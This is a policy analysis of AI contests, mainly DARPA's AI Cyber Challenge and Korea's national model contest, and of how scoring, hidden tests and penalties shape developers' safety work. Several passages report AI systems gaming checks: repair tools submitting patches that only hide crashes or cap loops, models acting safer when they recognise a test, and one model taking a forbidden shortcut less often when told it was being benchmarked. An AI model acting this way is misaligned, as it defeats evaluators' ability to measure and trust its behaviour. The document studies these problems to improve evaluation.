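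Testing a patch with the inputs that caused a crash cannot reveal every bad repair. Zhang and colleagues had two AI coding tools from 2025 repair the software flaws from the contest, then checked the results by hand. Of the patches that passed all the automatic tests, experts rejected 38% from one tool and 46% from the other. Some patches put an arbitrary limit on a loop instead of correcting the error that made it run forever. One patch stopped a crash in image software but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. A contest that relied on automatic tests alone would have rewarded many of these faulty patches.

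DARPA added rules against tricks it could foresee. Software often crashes because it frees the same piece of memory twice, and a team could prevent this by removing every instruction that frees memory, which would ruin the program in another way. The guide banned such patches, as well as patches that merely hid a crash from the detector, models that worked as lookup tables of known flaws, and attempts to recognise flaws from the organisers' writing style.

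DARPA could not list every possible trick, so it reserved the right to add rules at any time and audited the submissions afterwards. It could disqualify a team for exploiting the scoring system without fixing flaws. Teams that were unsure about a plan could ask first. These rules depended on officials' judgement, but they covered unforeseen tricks.

Late changes to rules meant to improve accuracy left one team less time to test its system. DARPA issued the second version of its guide on 6 June 2025, less than three weeks before the scored round. lkmidas writes that the final rulings on duplicates and accuracy led 42-b3yond-6ug to build two new components close to the deadline, which was "a nightmare for testing". The team later lost most of its patch points because of a submission bug, though it is not clear that the bug came from the rushed components.

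### Accuracy and stability in the final ranking

The final ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. The numbers of valid and invalid patches below follow from the totals and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report, which leave out duplicates:

| Team | Final score | Valid patches | Invalid patches | Points lost to inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 31 | 6 | 0.4 |
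| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 19 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 20 | 43 | 16.3 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 14 | 46 | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |

Theori dropped from second place to third because of a penalty for inaccuracy. Before the penalty it had 227 points and Trail of Bits had 220, so losing 16.3 points reduced its prize by $1.5 million. Theori still won $1.5 million, even though it submitted more than two invalid patches for every valid one.

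Fuzzing Brain, the team of Sheng and colleagues, finished ahead of Shellphish even though fewer than a quarter of its patches were valid and all of Shellphish's were. It had three more valid patches than Shellphish, and the penalty for its 46 invalid ones was too small to offset them. A software maintainer might well prefer Shellphish's results, because checking a bad patch takes time and accepting one can harm users.

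Theori's penalty probably had more to do with duplicate patches than with its willingness to guess. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the invalid patches from Theori and Fuzzing Brain came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because their systems wrote many patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Team Atlanta gives more weight to strategy. Its own system could write patches for unproven flaws, but the team decided after long debate and internal tests not to submit any. Theori got three correct patches by patching unproven flaws.

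Stability affected scores much more than accuracy did. Team Atlanta beat Trail of Bits by 173 points, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to systems that stopped working. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but scored very little after the third and fourth of seven phases, probably because one challenge, based on the network traffic inspection program Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory and never recovered.

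Sophisticated techniques mattered less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using ordinary methods would have reached the top three if it had run reliably throughout.

Team Atlanta had spread its work over several independent systems so that one failure would not stop the rest. Even so, a single line of code nearly made it fail. The line told the system not to patch any file with "fuzz" in its path, because such files usually belonged to the testing tools. Hours before the deadline, the team discovered that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the projects in a test, so the system would not have patched anything in those projects.

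DARPA had encouraged this kind of checking by holding three unscored rehearsals. In the second, Trail of Bits' system failed after three of 18 challenges because of a problem with filename length, according to the company's *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*. The company found the fault, and in the third rehearsal the system found or patched flaws in 20 of 26 challenges. In a tournament that scored every round, a small error like this could have eliminated the team that went on to finish second.

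Teams cared about reliability because a system stopped earning points when it stopped running. lkmidas recalls that 42-b3yond-6ug chose well-tested methods over more original ones for this reason. Reliability work helped both users and the score, so competition did not lead teams to neglect it.

### Harm beyond the contest

The teams' systems could also have damaged other people's software or helped attackers. DARPA limited the immediate danger by restricting the systems' internet access and testing patches on copies of the software, so a bad patch in the final could not break anyone's working program. When the systems found real flaws, the organisers arranged for the software's maintainers to hear about them privately. DARPA counted 18 such flaws, but the total in the later analysis is 25.

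The long-term effect is harder to judge. To accept a prize, finalists had to release their systems as open-source software. Maintainers can now use them to find and repair flaws, but attackers can also use them to search for flaws that nobody has repaired. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that the benefits of repair outweigh it. DARPA's scoring guide gave teams no points for making their systems harder to misuse.

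## Do consortia take more care than rival teams?

A consortium removes the reward for outranking a domestic rival, so its members have less reason to cut safety work. But each member can also leave that work to the others. The best evidence comes from biology, where scientists with less to gain from being first did more careful work. However, most of those scientists had not merged with competitors, but differed from their rivals in funding and purpose. South Korea plans a more concentrated national project for 2027, and the plans officials described in October contained no safety condition.

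### What a merger would change

In the 100-unit example, five teams each moved 40 units of compute from safety to capability and ended up with the same odds of surviving as before. If the five merged and had secure funding, the shift would gain them nothing, and the joint team would return to 50 units for safety.

A merged team also pays only once for work that its members would otherwise repeat. Suppose a new set of attack prompts costs 12 to write and would save each of five teams 5 in expected losses. No team would write the set for itself, but a consortium would because its total saving is 25.

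These gains depend on the terms of the funding. Suppose the consortium loses support worth 170 unless it matches a foreign model, and each point of capability adds 0.05 to its chance of doing so. It then puts about 1 unit into safety, as a team does in the first round of the hypothetical elimination contest. The consortium still has a foreign rival, even though the merger removed the domestic ones. In Gan's race model, too, one developer's restraint does not stop the others from racing.

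### Free riding and blurred responsibility

Holmström described the main weakness of joint work in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In his model, several people produce something together, nobody can tell who contributed what, and they divide the whole result among themselves. Each person would work the right amount only if they received the full value of what they added, but the shares can't add up to more than the whole. With five equal shares, a member whose work adds 10 receives 2, and so refuses any task if the effort is worth more than 2 to them.

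The security test from the earlier example costs 4 and saves the developer an expected 5 by making a data leak less likely. A lone developer with a secure grant runs it. In a consortium of five, a member that paid for the test from its own budget would save only 1, so no member runs it. If the consortium pays from a common budget, the test goes ahead. How partners divide the cost of safety work can therefore matter more than whether they have merged.

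Holmström proposes that an outsider pay every member if the joint result reaches a target and pay nobody otherwise. A member who neglects the work then risks losing their full payment. A government could be the outsider, but it would need a target that measures safety well. Partners who can read one another's code and test records can also free ride less easily than the people in Holmström's model.

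Adding partners can also weaken security. If twenty partners each hold a copy of the model weights, and each has an independent 2% chance of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 33%. Keeping the weights at one site avoids this added risk, but the partners still have to agree on who is responsible for a failure and who can stop a release.

A merger also leaves the government without rival domestic teams to compare. In Holmström's model, ranking people against one another helps an employer only because it reveals the luck they share. A government with one national model can't easily tell whether a poor result came from a hard problem or bad work. It can look at foreign models, but these had different budgets.

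### What happened when scientists had less reason to race

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this field to study whether racing lowers research quality. Scientists deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when they collected their data, when they deposited the structure and how well the structure fits the data. Hill and Stein narrowed 128,876 structures deposited between 1971 and 2018 to 20,434, mainly by limiting the study to new discoveries and to papers that reported a single structure.

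Their quality index combines three measures: how detailed the data are, how well the finished structure fits data the scientist had set aside, and how many of its chemical bonds have unlikely angles. None of these depends on how interesting the protein is. They measure speed as the time between collecting the data and depositing the structure. This leaves out the time spent growing the protein crystal, which can be the longest step, so they treat the results on speed with more caution.

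Hill and Stein counted a race when two teams had worked on the same or a very similar protein and the loser had already deposited its structure by the time the winner's became public. This measure misses a scientist who hurries because of a rival who never appears. Their main comparison therefore uses a protein's potential, meaning the number of citations that one could have predicted before the work began. Structures with high potential (the 90th percentile) differed from those with low potential (the 10th) in three ways:

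- They were 4 percentage points more likely to be part of a race, an increase of 60%.
- Scientists finished them more than two months faster.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The difficulty of working on important proteins does not seem to fully explain the low quality of their structures. Allowing for the size of each structure hardly changed the results. Hill and Stein then looked at structural genomics groups, federally funded scientists whose task is to deposit many different kinds of structure so that later discoveries become easier. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. Quality fell less steeply with potential in these groups than among other scientists, though difficulty should have affected both equally.

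Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in several sciences that varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. This is the closest evidence to an AI team's decision to skip a test, because the experiment covered quality checks directly and assigned the level of competition at random.

The comparison with structural genomics supports secure funding more clearly than it supports consortia. Some of these groups are large collaborations, but Hill and Stein chose them because their scientists care less about publishing first. A well-designed grant to a single laboratory could have the same effect. People who take such jobs may also differ from other scientists. Hill and Stein compare how quality changes with a protein's potential within each group, which removes any general difference in carefulness,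 but not one that appears only with important proteins.

The contests also differ in that finishing work on a protein two months early can win the race, whereas an AI team gains nothing by submitting before the evaluation date. The finding that people do less checking when there is a reward for winning still carries over.

In biology, later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the experiments, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can also repair a model later, but it cannot take back leaked data or weights that people have already downloaded.

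### Four public AI consortia

Japan, the European Union, Switzerland and the Netherlands have all paid for joint language models without a series of cuts:

| Project | Members | Money or scale | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp (Japan) | The National Institute of Informatics and more than 1,500 participants from universities and companies | Open membership since May 2023 | A model with 172 billion parameters in December 2024 |
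| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | 20 companies, universities and computing centres | €37.4 million for three years from February 2025 | Small reference models in 2025 |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre | 15 trillion tokens of training data | Models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in September 2025 |
| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | The research organisation TNO, the computing cooperative SURF and the national forensic institute | €13.5 million, awarded in 2023 | Started training in June 2025 |

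LLM-jp is the best example of shared safety work. It has a safety working group, and its members helped produce AnswerCarefully, a set of 1,800 risky questions with reference answers written by hand for Japanese users. Other developers can use the set. But this kind of sharing doesn't require a consortium, since KT, a single company, also published its safety benchmarks.

The Swiss and Dutch projects have put much of their effort into using data lawfully. The Apertus developers excluded web pages whose owners had opted out, even pages collected before the opt-out, and used a training method that makes the model less likely to repeat its training text word for word. GPT-NL reached an agreement with Dutch news publishers. This work protects authors and people whose details appear in the data, but it doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

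GPT-NL started training about a year and a half after its award, while SK Telecom built a whole model in about four months. Some of the Dutch delay went into getting permission to use data, and some may simply reflect the difficulty of coordinating partners. But consortia are not always small or slow. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, four times as many as the main run of LG's first contest model.

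These four projects can't show whether merging the Korean teams would make them more careful. Universities and public institutes lead most of the work, and they may value openness and lawful data however they are funded. They also have fewer customers to lose than SK Telecom or LG. A fairer test would give comparable companies the same money, put some in a consortium and others in a contest, and compare their safety budgets.

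### Consortia inside the Korean contest

Korea's contestants already work in consortia, so they can face pressure from rival groups and free riding within their own at the same time. ETRI, a state electronics research institute, joined NC AI's group in 2025 and contributed methods from its own national projects on language, images and sound. One of its sections was working on the safety of models that combine images and text. When the ministry eliminated NC AI in January 2026, ETRI lost its place too, regardless of how good its own work had been.

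A consortium partner has reason to put little into safety, because the whole consortium shares any benefit and may be eliminated before it can use the result. A grant to ETRI for safety work on all five teams' models would have avoided both problems.

### From a contest to one large project

By August 2026 the ministry doubted that spreading processors across several teams could produce a leading model. Leading American models scored between 61 and 63 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 47 for Motif. The ministry calculated that a team needed a score above 57 to meet the project's target, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models*.

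By late September, reports said the ministry was considering whether to hold the third evaluation and whether to set up a special purpose company, a firm created for a single project, to build a frontier model. The ministry said it had decided neither, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Bae, the minister, promised that the evaluation would go ahead. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, objected that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began, and that Korea had lacked a strategy.

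On 2 October Ryu, the second vice-minister, presented a separate frontier programme to run alongside the contest. He said the ministry had asked companies and experts whether more processors under the existing format would close the gap. They agreed that Korea had to concentrate its resources (Ahn Se-jun, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). Ryu also admitted that the contest had stigmatised the companies it eliminated, but called this unavoidable (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). He argued for pooling on grounds of scale and did not claim that it would make developers more careful.

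Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reported in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* that the plan provides 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion won for training data. Another 25 billion won to train specialists brings the total to 4.675 trillion, which is probably why some reports give 4.6 trillion and others 4.7 trillion ($3.5 billion). The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (Kim Dong-won, 2026).

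### Who may enter the frontier programme

The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed, choose the developer as early as February 2027 and start work in March. Single companies, consortia and special purpose entities may apply, according to IT之家's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The government will buy shares instead of giving a grant, so the state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the finances. Private investors must match the government's money.

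The contest's two winners will not enter automatically. Bae told lawmakers on 23 October that the ministry had first considered giving them the work. According to Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, the ministry changed the plan because giving each company more than 10,000 processors instead of about 1,000 could look like favouritism. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, still feared that a company with 16 trillion won of public and private capital would become a monopoly for a favoured group.

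Officials left many of the terms open that month, including the selection criteria, the role of foreign investors and whether to create a special purpose company. Yoo (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies could not tell what they would gain by taking part. On capability, Ryu hoped for a model close to the best open Chinese ones, and the ministry was working on a more specific target than reaching 95% of the frontier. Neither Ryu nor Bae announced a goal for security, capability testing or the right to delay a release.

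The law may fill part of this gap. Unlike the contest models, a frontier model could exceed the AI Basic Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. To reach it in 90 days, 10,000 processors would each have to perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is a little over half the peak speed of the older B200 at the 16-bit precision common in training, and Vera Rubin is faster. The Act's main safety duty could therefore apply to the developer, whether a consortium or a single company.

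A special purpose company would have one advantage over a loose consortium, because a single board would answer for the model. As a shareholder, the government would have a reason to favor caution, since it would bear part of the loss from an accident. But it would also lose money when the company delayed a product or published a bad test result, so someone outside the company would need to decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

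### Why the new programme could add to the pressure

The ministry says the frontier programme is separate from the contest, but it plans to use the contest's results when it picks the developer. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* that the ministry is also considering giving the two winners extra credit or priority. Surviving the third round could therefore be worth much more than the support originally offered for it.

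Under the original plan, each winner receives 1,000 processors throughout 2027, worth about 80 billion won at the rental price the ministry gave in August. The frontier investment is almost 60 times as large. If winning the contest raised a team's chance of getting that investment by 5 percentage points, and the team valued it at a third of its face value because the state would own shares, the better chance would be worth about 78 billion won, nearly doubling the value of survival. Unless the third round rewards safety, the teams would have even more reason to move engineers to scored work.

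The overlapping dates make this worse. The third round runs until the end of January, with the final evaluation in mid-February, but the ministry planned to open applications for the frontier programme in December. An expert who had judged the contest told Lee Na-yeon that the overlap was bound to confuse companies. A team may also have to prepare its model for one competition and its proposal for the other in the same weeks, when it would otherwise have some time for testing.

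The frontier programme itself may involve less pressure once the ministry has chosen a developer, since no domestic rival could then replace that developer. The programme would resemble the EU's grant to EUROPA in this respect. The developer would still have to satisfy investors and keep up with Chinese models, and how much pressure this created would depend on what happened if it missed its target.

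### Competing on capability and sharing safety work

A mixed design would keep several teams in competition but have them share safety tests, incident reports and red-team staff, who attack a model to find its faults. The government could still compare competing designs, and the teams would not each pay for the same safety work. Small companies such as Motif would gain most, because they can hardly employ experts in every kind of misuse.

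Sharing safety staff does not by itself make teams want to do more safety work. In the 100-unit example, a team in a contest that scores only capability spends 10 units on safety. If the government gives each team another 10 units of free safety work that can replace the team's own, the team cuts its own safety spending to 1 unit and moves the other 9 into capability. Total safety work rises only from 10 units to 11. The shared staff should therefore do work that teams would otherwise skip, such as dangerous-capability tests, and the contest terms should stop teams from using the help to replace work they already do.

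Competition can also discourage teams from reporting incidents. Suppose a team discovers that a dataset used by all five contestants makes their models unreliable, lowering each score by 1 point. If the team repairs its own model and says nothing, it gains a point on every rival. If survival is worth 170 and each point adds 0.05 to the chance of surviving, staying silent is worth 8.5. Under a voluntary system, teams would probably withhold the reports that their rivals most need.

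In the United States, pilots report near misses to NASA, not to the regulator that can punish them, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. A contest could follow this precedent by requiring teams to report faults to a body that has no part in the ranking and forbidding the judges to see who reported what. Hiding a reporter's identity would be harder with only three teams left than it is among thousands of pilots.

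Shared red-team staff would also need a schedule. If one group needs three weeks per model, it needs nine weeks to test three contestants' models. The first team would then have six weeks to change its model after the test, and the staff might have to test it again. Separate groups, or different submission dates, would solve this at some extra cost.

The staff of a shared safety service would see unreleased models from every contestant, so they should not work for any contestant. The Korean AI Safety Institute seems the obvious host, but it is part of ETRI. In the first round, ETRI was a member of NC AI's team while the institute was helping to assess the contestants' safety. There is no sign that this helped NC AI, which was eliminated for a low score. The service would still need to be separate from any institute that enters the contest, and its staff would need permission to publish results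 that embarrass the ministry.

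## Which scoring rules and contest terms would reward care?

A contest rewards care if extra safety work raises a team's chance of staying in. That depends partly on how the organiser combines safety with capability in the scoring, and partly on whether the safety test can distinguish careful teams from careless ones.

### Weights, gates and multipliers

Suppose team A scores 80 for capability and 50 for safety, and team B scores 70 and 90. If safety has a weight of 10%, A wins by 77 points to 72. B wins only if the weight is above 20%. If the organiser instead multiplies each team's capability score by its safety score, taken as a percentage, B wins by 63 to 40. A safety gate at 60 removes A, but a gate at 50 lets both teams through, and A then wins on capability.

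In the 100-unit example, a team divides its compute between capability (c) and safety (s), and each rule leads it to a different split. The table assumes that √c and √s earn points at the same rate before the organiser applies any weights. For the multipliers, the safety rate is √s/10, so a team would need to put all 100 units into safety to reach 100%. The survival value of 40 comes from the original example, and 170 is the value of passing the first of three rounds.

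| Scoring rule | Units for safety if survival is worth 40 | Units for safety if survival is worth 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability only | 10 | 1 |
| Safety weight of 10% | 16 | 4 |
| Safety weight of 30% | 31 | 21 |
| Equal weights | 50 | 50 |
| Gate at 30 units, then capability only | 30 | 30 |
| Capability × safety rate | 50 | 50 |
| Capability × softened safety rate | 27 | 24 |

A small weight on safety loses most of its effect when the stakes rise. With a weight of 10%, the contest rewards capability nine times as much as safety, and at a survival value of 170 the contest matters far more to the team than the market does. The gate and the plain multiplier keep much more of their effect. The softened multiplier is the AI Cyber Challenge's accuracy formula, which deducts little from a team that falls somewhat short of perfect.

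Teams might even welcome a gate that required 30 units of safety compute. A team that went from 10 units to 30 alone would lose about 4 in value, but if all five teams had to do it, no team's odds would change and each would gain 4.8 in the market. However, the gate would give them no reason to go above 30 units.

Multiplying capability by safety has different weaknesses. A strong model can still make up for poor safety, since 80 × 0.6 is more than 50 × 0.9. The weakest teams, which have the most reason to gamble, also gain the least from care, because another percentage point of safety adds 0.8 points for a team with a capability score of 80 but only 0.4 for a team with a score of 40.

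Reserving extra compute for safety does less than any of these rules, because the team moves its own compute away from safety, as it does when it gets free safety staff. The organiser could require the reserved compute to be added to what the team already uses for safety, but a team that expected this rule would under-report that amount beforehand.

### When every team scores near the top

The table assumes that more safety work always produces a higher safety score. On many real tests, it barely raises the score. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HELM Safety, a set of five benchmarks whose results are averaged into a single score. On three of the four benchmarks that cover harmful requests, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every question. Only the fourth, HarmBench, still separated the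 models well, with an average pass rate of 67%.

Giving the safety score a larger weight would not fix such a test. The reward for another hour of safety work is the weight times the rise in the safety score, and the score barely rises when it is already near the top. If five teams' safety scores range from 96% to 98%, the test puts the best team ahead of the worst by 0.2 points at a weight of 10% and by 1 point at a weight of 50%.

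An easy test still has some use as a gate, because a team that abandoned safety training would score well below the others. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) gives a reason to design some ratings this way. In its model, a rating agency sees a noisy signal of someone's effort and decides how much of it to show to buyers. When effort mainly makes results more consistent, as maintenance does, very good results owe little to effort. The rating that encourages the most effort then puts all the high results in one class and shows exactly how bad the low ones are. Much safety work resembles maintenance in this respect, although the model does not include a contest.

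An organiser who wants teams to keep improving could give them the same reward each time they halve their failure rate. Going from 4% failures to 2% would then earn as much as going from 40% to 20%. But on a test of 100 prompts, the drop from 4% to 2% is only two fewer failures, and luck alone often produces a difference that small.

### Luck and poor measures

If one model fails on 2% of harmful requests and another on 4%, the worse model will do at least as well on a 100-prompt test about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 prompts, this happens less than 1% of the time. A short test with a large weight would therefore eliminate some careful teams by accident. It would also weaken the incentive to take care, as luck weakens incentives in Lazear and Rosen's model.

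Organisers who borrow existing tests often won't know how large the error is. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, usually without confidence intervals.

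The scoring formula can also reward a model that shows no judgement. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model has to decide whether a recorded agent behaved unsafely. The headline score combines the share of unsafe cases that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Averaging the accuracy on safe cases with the accuracy on unsafe ones solves this, because the program then scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

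The same 18 models also ranked quite differently on three of the benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising safe behaviour on R-Judge. AgentHarm's score does not separate an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails, so a weak model can look safe. Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmarks measure different things and need not agree. In a contest, though, an official who picks the test may also pick the winner, and teams have good reason to lobby for the test that suits them.

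The choice of grader raises the same problem. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that conclusions about how retraining affects safety can change with the benchmark and the automated grader. Models sometimes gave incoherent answers to safety prompts, and automated graders were unreliable at judging them. An organiser can commit to a benchmark and grader before teams submit anything, and have people check a sample of the grades.

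Even a precise score may be a poor measure of harm. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often the request occurs in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of prompts for sexual content. But sexual content made up about 6% of real conversations and self-harm 0.05%. By this formula, users would receive bad answers about sexual content about 800 times as often as bad answers about self-harm. The two kinds of answer do different amounts of damage, so the organiser would also have to judge severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

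Frequency and severity can also be scored only for dangers that someone has already listed. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks test only known types of risk with fixed prompts. Points on such a test give a team a reason to prevent those failures but not to look for others.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it can tell that someone is testing it. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the weakest models would correctly pick out the test 76% of the time and the strongest 89%. Newer models from the same company did better than older ones. Teams behind the frontier will soon have this problem too. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness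 to nearly the American level in a few months.

Models that recognise a test do not always behave differently, and when they do, the direction of the change varies. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader, and 12.2% of those that described the situation as real. Some of the drop may therefore come from any hint that the answer matters.

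*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that six models made safe choices less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but explaining what the test was for improved its results a lot, and a false explanation made them much worse. A contest could therefore penalise a safe model that misunderstood the question, and reward a team for teaching its model to guess what the judges want.

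The newest models may respond more strongly to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a related model, linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company said little about how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

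If every contestant's model improved by the same amount under test, the ranking would stay the same and only a gate would be misleading. The two versions of Fable suggest that the effect can differ greatly between models, which would make the ranking wrong too.

A team could cause this unintentionally or on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which training models on documents about test design made them score as safer, although they never mentioned a test. Judges who looked for suspicious remarks in the models' reasoning would have found none.

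Organisers can make tests harder for models to recognise by basing them on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes a method that removes names and other identifying details from such conversations and has a new model write the next reply. Outsiders have fewer conversations to use. OpenAI examined whether about 100,000 public conversations could stand in for private data, and cautions that people now use AI differently, so older conversations may not reveal current failures. In Korea, the members of the public who rated the models could have supplied recent conversations, with their consent.

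The UK's AI Security Institute has also tried realistic scenarios. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 rarely said it believed it was in a safety evaluation. But a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Judges could therefore run some scenarios twice, once telling the model it is a test, and count the worse result. Those scenarios would need twice as many runs, but teams would have a reason to make their models behave the same way whether or not they are told about the test.

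### Hidden and changing tests

If teams know the questions, they can train on them. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Training a model largely on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a more direct problem, in which models recite test questions and answers that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base averaged 85.2 over 20 benchmarks, the highest of four models. Without credit for the questions it could recite, it scored 68.6, the lowest of the four.

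A hidden test prevents this as long as it stays hidden. The Korean ministry already uses one. Kim (2026) reported in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points* that the national benchmark was confidential. JAI-Trust (2026), a Japanese project to build safety benchmarks, has designed a more elaborate version, described in *評価プラットフォーム*. A server sends prompts to the developer's computer one at a time and mixes in dummies, so the developer cannot tell which ones count. It returns a final result but does not grade individual answers. Where teams have to publish their models anyway, the organiser can run the models itself and avoid sending the teams any prompts.

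Keeping test questions secret matters more in some cases than in others. *GIM*, a 2026 benchmark, ranked 47 model configurations almost identically on its public and private halves. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, found that 13 models' scores differed by at most 0.16 points between released and hidden questions. Both benchmarks were new, so developers had probably had little time to tune for them. Contestants, however, have a reason to tune. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes an AI contest in 2025 where one entry lost 26 points between the public and private tests. Another rose from 45 to 64 and would have overtaken several entries that had beaten it by 18 points on the public test.

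Secret questions make a contest less accountable. Motif objected to expert marks that it could not check, and a team that lost its place on secret questions would have even stronger grounds to object. JAI-Trust lists this conflict between transparency and fairness as unresolved. *NitiBench+* partly addresses it by making some questions public, hiding others, and keeping a reserve to replace the hidden set if it leaks. A contest could publish the hidden questions after each round and write new ones for the next, but this would require money and specialists every six months.

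Teams can exploit even a hidden test if they may take it repeatedly. Suppose a gate requires safe answers to at least 95 of 100 prompts. A model that answers safely 90% of the time has about a 6% chance of passing on one try, but a 45% chance of passing at least once in ten tries on fresh prompts. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in one month before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and the test had a standard error of 3 points, the best score would be about 6 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues recommend a published limit on private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores. A state contest could allow one official attempt per round and one rehearsal that does not count.

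An organiser can hide the scoring weights as well as the questions. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies workers who know which of two tasks is easier and would neglect the other. Workers who dislike risk divide their effort more evenly when they don't know which task will earn more. By analogy, the judges could draw lots after submission to decide which part of safety counts double. Such a scheme exposes workers to more risk and does little to restrain those who don't mind it. A trailing team that needs luck to catch up might put all its effort into one part.

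### Attacks by rivals and outsiders

A fixed set of questions tests only for problems its writers thought of, whereas an attacker can follow up a weakness. If the organiser paid outsiders for each new way they found to make a model cause serious harm, and deducted points from its developer each time, the developer would have to prepare for attacks it could not predict.

Rivals have a reason to attack each other's models, as they did each other's entries in NIST's encryption contests, but that reason may be weak. If a successful attack takes one point from the victim, the victim's chance of surviving falls by 5 percentage points and each of its four rivals gains a quarter of that. With survival worth 170, the attacker gains about 2, but so does each of the other three, so rivals may do too little of this work unless the organiser pays for it. They will also attack selectively. A team in last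 place gains most by attacking the team just above it, and two teams could agree to leave each other alone. Outsiders would spread their efforts more fairly if they got the same fee whichever model they broke and didn't know which company made it.

Attackers will submit dozens of small variations on one trick if each earns a fee, so judges have to group them and grade their severity. A developer might also pay friends to use up the budget by reporting trivial flaws first. Attackers would have to report in confidence, since publishing a working attack on a model with open weights could help criminals before anyone has a fix.

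### Penalties and delayed payments

An incident penalty takes points or money from a team when its model causes harm in use. It covers what happens after release, which a test before release cannot measure.

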